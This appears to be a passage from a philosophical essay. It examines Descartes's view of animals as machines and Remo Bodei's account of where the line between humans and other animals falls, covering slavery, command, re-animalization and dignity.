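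As Newman recognises, this reply also weakens Descartes's case, because if people sometimes do by thought what they do at other times mechanically, resemblance cannot show that animals always act mechanically. Descartes has to rely instead on the argument from speech, and on the principle of not adding a soul where a mechanism is enough. He is good at spotting cases where animals seem to follow a routine without serving its purpose. He had heard that some animals bury their dead, but he noted that dogs and cats also scratch the earth as if to bury their excrement and hardly ever bury it.

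Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and philosopher, put the objection more sharply in 1641. He told Descartes that feeling in animals does not differ from human feeling, so Descartes should call it thought too and admit that animals have a mind something like his own. He also complained that Descartes explained animal behaviour by blind impulse but similar human behaviour by something quite different. Descartes answered that the mind can discover by reflection that it thinks, but not whether animals do. It can only investigate that by examining their behaviour and reasoning back from effects to causes.

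The answer is fair, but it applies to other people as well. Descartes cannot observe from within whether Gassendi thinks, any more than he can with a dog, so he knows Gassendi's mind only through its effects. This explains why his argument relies so heavily on speech. Without it, he would have no better evidence of thought in other people than Montaigne had of thought in animals.

### Malebranche and La Mettrie

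Later writers were less hesitant. The French priest Nicolas Malebranche held that animals feel no pain. *El hombre, el animal y la máquina*, a book on the changing idea of human nature, repeats a story, which may well be a legend, that he beat dogs and, when they howled, compared them to a clock striking the hour. His motives were partly theological. Marcialis connects the denial of animal suffering in Malebranche and other Cartesians with God's goodness and justice, because a just God would not let innocent creatures suffer. This argument is close to Pereira's argument from the kindness of nature and has the same weakness. Its conclusion would suit a believer's theology, but it gives no independent evidence that animals don't suffer.

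In *L'Homme machine* ("Man a Machine", 1747), the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie accepted that animals are machines and argued that humans are too, with no immaterial soul. But he thought that organised matter could feel, so he held that animals have feelings. He suggested that a teacher might train an ape to speak with the methods used for deaf pupils. Descartes had already insisted in the *Discourse* that a rational soul cannot arise from matter. His remark that deaf people invent signs without waiting for a teacher is a better reply to La Mettrie, but it counts only against the hope of training apes. It does not show that an immaterial soul enables people to invent signs.

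### The animal-machine beside Bodei's history

The comparison below is not Bodei's own, since he does not mention Descartes's view of animals in the opening of his introduction, and neither Arces nor Borsari, who follows the chapter on animality closely, reports any such passage. Bodei's earlier work on Descartes concerns human inner life. *Le minacce della ragione*, a study of fear in Descartes's *Passions of the Soul*, refers readers to his *Geometria delle passioni* (1991) on that subject. In *Le passioni e le alternative del moderno*, a review of Bodei's book, Cerrato (2011) recalls that philosophers often regarded the passions as the human share in the animal sphere. Bodei uses "animality" in this sense.

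Bodei begins by pairing slaves with dogs and horses that understand orders. Descartes would not have accepted this pairing. He held that a horse obeys without understanding anything, because fear of the whip or hope of food moves its body, as the wish to eat moved the magpie's throat. But in his view a slave who can answer a question has a complete rational soul.

In his letter to Newcastle, Descartes rejects the claim, made by Montaigne and his follower Pierre Charron, that some human beings differ more from others than a human being differs from an animal. Bodei quotes nearly the same claim from Locke. Descartes replies that every human being, however imperfect, uses signs to express thoughts, and that no animal, however perfect, uses them to express anything beyond its passions. This reply bears directly on slavery, although Descartes does not apply it in that way.

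Descartes's test leaves no intermediate rank for Aristotle's natural slave. A master who wanted to keep slaves would need some other excuse, and slaveholders historically found many. The same test counts against animals, because Descartes puts even the cleverest dog in the same category as the oyster.

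## Where Bodei draws the line between humans and other animals

Descartes separated all humans from other animals. The older theories that Bodei studies in the first part of his book divided humanity itself, placing slaves, and later conquered peoples, closer to animals. In chapter 6, Bodei asks where humanity as a whole stands in relation to other animals.

### A line inside humanity

The people who drew the older line also decided which side of it they were on. Bodei points out in his introduction that they then gave themselves the right to subdue anyone who had not reached the perfection they claimed. His example is Robinson Crusoe, who gives a cannibal the name Friday and tells him, "Call me master".

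In the sixteenth century, Spanish scholars argued in this way about the peoples of the Americas. Arces notes that Bodei focuses on the dispute between the humanist Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda and the bishop Bartolomé de Las Casas over whether Spain could justly make war on them. As with Aristotle's slaves, the question was whether such people could ever become fully human. According to Sapienza Università di Roma, one view in the debate was that the Indians were like children, who needed a Christian education and would otherwise remain ferocious man-eaters. This was a little more generous than comparing them with oxen, because children grow up, but it left the Spaniards to decide when the Indians had matured. Las Casas asked his contemporaries to judge even cannibalism in the context of the civilisation that practised it, though he never doubted that Christianity was superior.

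Bodei's most uncomfortable example is Locke, whom he calls the noble father of liberalism. Locke helped make laws on slavery for the colony of Carolina and, according to Bodei, thought slavery just, especially for black people. As evidence, Bodei quotes Locke's remark that there is a greater distance between some men and others than between some men and animals. Bodei wants to remind readers that the idea of freedom developed in slave-owning societies, where being free meant above all not belonging to a master.

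The remark is weaker evidence than the Carolina laws. Locke makes it in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* while discussing how much people differ in their ability to understand and reason, and he does not mention slavery there. It becomes a defence of slavery only if someone adds that those who understand more may own those who understand less, which is close to Aristotle's assumption. Without that addition, the remark could just as easily raise the standing of animals, since it places some of them close to some people. In his introduction, Bodei considers only how such comparisons affected people.

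### Reason, war and command

Borsari, quoting closely, reports that Bodei begins chapter 6 by tracing the alliance between logos (reason) and *polemos* (war) to a terror of falling back into a formless, beastlike state of nature. The alliance gave reason an enemy that nobody could defeat for good, because every human being's drive for self-preservation makes people aggressive towards one another. Reason became despotic in trying to defeat it, and the repression of instinct caused the unhappiness that Sigmund Freud described in *Civilization and Its Discontents*.

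Bodei thinks Nietzsche was partly right that people use this fanaticism of reason to ward off their own instincts. But he wants civilisation, by which he mainly means education and democratic politics, to restrain war and the selfishness of individuals and groups, rather than have people give in to their instincts.

How far this can succeed depends on whether humans can leave animality behind. Freud, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz and the writer Elias Canetti, whom Bodei calls "continuists", think that nobody can leave it behind completely. In their view, overcoming the instinct of self-preservation would take a superhuman effort.

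Bodei finds Canetti especially useful. German distinguishes *Menschheit*, the human species, from *Humanität*, humanity as a value, and Bodei credits Canetti with looking at the species before it began to celebrate itself as the bearer of civilisation. Canetti's theory of command, which Bodei had already discussed in a 2012 essay on obedience, takes this approach. According to *Andante doloroso* (Emmenegger, Gallino and Gorgone, 2022), an article on that essay, Canetti derives command from a predator's roar, which makes its prey run at once. Tame animals respond to more refined orders, though they too lack language.

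A human order keeps something of the roar. In chapter 6 Bodei writes that its force depends on the threat of death behind it, and that techniques of power try to keep people at the level of the dog or the horse. In Canetti's image, each order leaves a thorn in the recipient's flesh. Decades later the wound may be open or scarred over, and it can lead a person to freedom or to resignation. People become relatively free by refusing new thorns and pulling out the old ones. Nobody becomes wholly free, and in the 2012 essay Bodei says that there is no way out of relations of power.

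Canetti's theory undermines the old division between masters and slaves, because everyone grows up under orders and carries the thorns they leave. All humans then share obedience with dogs and horses, and it no longer marks an inferior kind of person. The theory's starting point, the lion's roar, is less convincing. A master gives an order so that somebody will carry it out, but a lion that roars at an antelope does not want it to run away. The roar may explain why orders frighten people, but not how a dog or a servant knows what to do.

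### Humaniqueness and the conceit of the species

The opposing view, for which Bodei uses the English coinage "humaniqueness", is that a sharp break separates humans from every other species. The difficulty he sees is that its defenders need animals as a standard of comparison to say what a human being is, whether they name qualities that make humans superior or describe humans as whatever animals are not. Borsari describes this predicament with a Latin phrase, "neither with you nor without you".

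In Borsari's account, the Greeks before Christianity were better off because they assumed that humans and animals belonged to a common kind, the *zoon*. Later thinkers risked swinging between reducing humans to animals and separating them from animals altogether. But the shared category did not make the Greeks gentler toward animals. Aristotle used it and still held that other animals exist for the sake of humans.

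Bodei also considers the harm humans did to themselves in gaining self-mastery. He accepts the claim of Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, the German philosophers who wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, that humanity had to treat itself terribly before a stable self could form. He calls humankind a harmful animal, meaning harmful to plants as well as other animals, and objects that a species claiming absolute dominion over them forgets that it is mortal too.

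Bodei calls this attitude the conceit of the species. He adapts the term from the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico, who wrote about the conceit of nations, each of which believes that it became civilised before the others. Bodei writes that the conceit of the species has in time led humans to despise animals and even nature itself. He accepts that civilisation has changed human life, since people live in artificial surroundings, starting with language, but he objects to the contempt that people have added to this difference.

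Bodei cites Baruch Spinoza against this contempt. Spinoza denied that human beings are an empire within an empire; they are one part of nature, so they cannot set themselves against the whole and rule it. This corrects an exaggerated view of human power but does little for animals. Spinoza accepted that animals feel, yet thought people may use them as they please because their nature differs from ours. A case for protecting animals therefore needs a further reason, one that Spinoza did not accept.

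The subheading "A Fish Better than Us" appears at about this point in the chapter, two pages before the subheading on hospitable reason in the Spanish edition. Its position suggests that it belongs to the attack on human superiority. But neither Borsari nor Arces mentions a fish, so it is uncertain which fish Bodei meant and what it does better.

### Hospitable reason

Bodei criticizes human pride, but he does not want this to become a criticism of reason. He recalls Bertrand Russell's warning that truth is partial and provisional, so it helps to consider many points of view. In his opinion, people discredit reason when they use it to exclude, humiliate and exploit those who do not meet some political, religious or cultural standard, or when they imagine it as a fortress on constant alert for barbarians.

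Hospitable reason would include what this defensive reason excludes. Bodei models it on psychoanalysis, in which a person who represses a desire uses energy to keep it down, and can put that energy to better use after accepting that the desire exists. In the introduction, he describes the same ideal in social terms, as reason that does not depend on hostility towards people outside our group.

He then proposes a thought experiment. Suppose machines provided everything people need to live, so that nobody had to risk death to overcome animality. Would anything still force people to fight over scarce resources? Bodei treats complete security as a limit that societies can approach but never reach. He intends the experiment to show why the instinct of self-preservation persists and how to reduce its influence. If societies gradually meet people's basic needs, the instinct remains but affects people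 less. Arces reads Bodei's insistence on the experiment as a barely veiled confidence that things could develop this way.

However, people also fight for reasons other than scarcity. Hegel's two fighters risk their lives for recognition, and a machine that bakes bread cannot settle which of them recognises the other. Bodei partly allows for this by including a need for meaning, alongside physical needs, among the elementary needs in his experiment. But the machines in it supply only subsistence, so people must still meet the need for meaning themselves, which is harder.

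The experiment gives some support to Rigotti, who reads Bodei as doubting the "dogma" that humans can never escape their inborn aggression. If people fight less when they are more secure, their aggression is not simply inevitable. Rigotti attributes the dogma to Freud, Canetti, Lorenz, the journalist Oriana Fallaci and the psychologist James Hillman. She finds Bodei close to Hannah Arendt, for whom politics meant power that citizens share rather than the rule of some over others.

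Borsari's quotations make Bodei sound less hopeful. Bodei describes the drives of self-preservation as impossible to root out, and his 2012 remark that nobody gets out of relations of power is hard to reconcile with Arendt. Rigotti is probably right that Bodei does not think aggression must always govern how people live together, but Bodei seems to agree with the continuists that the source of aggression will remain.

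### The fear of re-animalization

In chapter 5, Bodei discusses a much less hopeful view of what happens when people's needs are satisfied. Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who gave influential lectures on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, thought that humans developed through struggle and opposition. He expected people to become animals again, a process called re-animalization, because this development ends once they are satisfied as consumers.

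Bodei notes that Kojève's predictions have not come true, nor have those of Francis Fukuyama, who revived the idea of an end of history. But he thinks the problem has returned in a different form. The future has become less secure, and he asks whether a "decivilisation" is beginning, in which people lose the autonomy that Kant and the Enlightenment hoped for and settle for satisfying narrower material and psychological needs. Meanwhile, they are transferring logos and will, in the form of algorithms, to devices that can make decisions.

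He had expressed a similar worry in the 2012 essay. As Emmenegger and colleagues report, he discussed the breeding of people for their social roles in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and concluded that conditioning is now a greater danger than eugenics. People may become passive and obedient if someone meets their basic needs and dampens every other ambition. In Franz Kafka's unfinished story *The Burrow*, an animal hesitates between its warm, safe home and the better hunting outside. Bodei took the burrow as an image of the comfort people can find in obedience.

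Bodei therefore treats satisfying basic needs as a path to peace in chapter 6 but as a risk of servitude in chapter 5. The two chapters are consistent only if physical satisfaction is not enough, so his argument depends on the need for meaning. A society that supplied food and entertainment but gave people nothing to aim at would come close to what Kojève described.

The word "re-animalization" is also unfair to most animals. A wild animal spends much of its life looking for food and avoiding danger, as Kafka's burrower does when it goes out to hunt. Kojève's satisfied consumer is more like an animal that people keep and feed.

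### Dignity as a human achievement

Borsari sees chapter 7, on dignity, as Bodei's response to the risk that the line between humans and other animals will disappear. Bodei starts by contrasting two views of human worth. Thomas Hobbes thought a man's value was his price, meaning what others would pay for the use of his power. Kant thought human beings have no price, only a dignity that is the same for everyone.

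Marzano explains that Bodei wants the protection such dignity offers, which he compares to a suit of armour, but doubts that anyone can still find a solid basis for dignity in human nature. He thinks people built it up through struggles and ideas, as a "dam against the inhuman", and later gave it legal form, rather than having it in the way they have sight. In his view, people become free, equal and endowed with dignity rather than being born so.

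Marzano replies that a dam that depends on civilisation may fail if civilisation breaks down. Article 109 of Germany's 1919 Weimar Constitution made everyone equal before the law, but after 1933 racist laws turned millions of people into "non-persons". She proposes treating dignity as a consequence of human vulnerability and connecting it with the desire for an autonomous life.

If humans do not have dignity by nature, as Bodei holds, then animals do not lack it by nature either, and a society could extend some of the protection it gives to them. Bodei does not propose this, and his reasons for valuing dignity make it difficult. He says that people won dignity by struggling for it and that it serves the long-term interest of individuals and societies. An ox cannot struggle for legal recognition, and protecting it may not serve any human interest. Vulnerability looks like a more promising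 basis for protecting animals, since they are obviously vulnerable, but Marzano discusses only human vulnerability.

### Whether animals have a moral claim

Borsari's main criticism is that Bodei thinks of the relation to nature and animality primarily as a risk of regression. Much of Bodei's writing supports this reading. His discussions of the Greek terror of a beastlike state, re-animalization and decivilisation all involve the fear that people will sink below civilisation. The passages on the harmful animal and the conceit of the species are exceptions.

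Borsari looks for a remedy in Bodei's 1998 essay on Adorno. In it, Bodei explains how human consciousness arose by cutting itself off from nature and forgetting that it still depended on it. Adorno had described a wish to stop striving and abandon oneself to nature. Bodei says this wish only appears regressive, because it interrupts the endless effort to conquer nature inside and outside us. He also discusses art as a way to stay in touch with the world without trying to rule it, since an artist can accept that an object exists independently and that its essence escapes us. In his account of Adorno, things can "speak to us" only when we give up dominion over nature.

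The essay allows us to think of nature as something people belong to, not only as something they might fall back into. Borsari goes further, writing that non-human animals share a common destiny that calls for release from domination. This conclusion is his own, and he warns against reading Bodei's reconstruction of Adorno directly as Bodei's own view. The essay also deals with nature and objects in general, so it gives no particular reason to treat a horse differently from a landscape.

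In the passages that Borsari and Arces quote, Bodei never says that animals have rights, dignity or interests that people must respect. He comes closest when he calls humans harmful to other living beings, because harm is normally a reason against doing something. But he includes plants in the same remark, so he is not appealing to the capacity to suffer. His arguments against absolute dominion are about human beings, who are mortal, belong to nature and have no good reason to despise the rest of it, so a farmer could accept them and still work his horse as hard as before.
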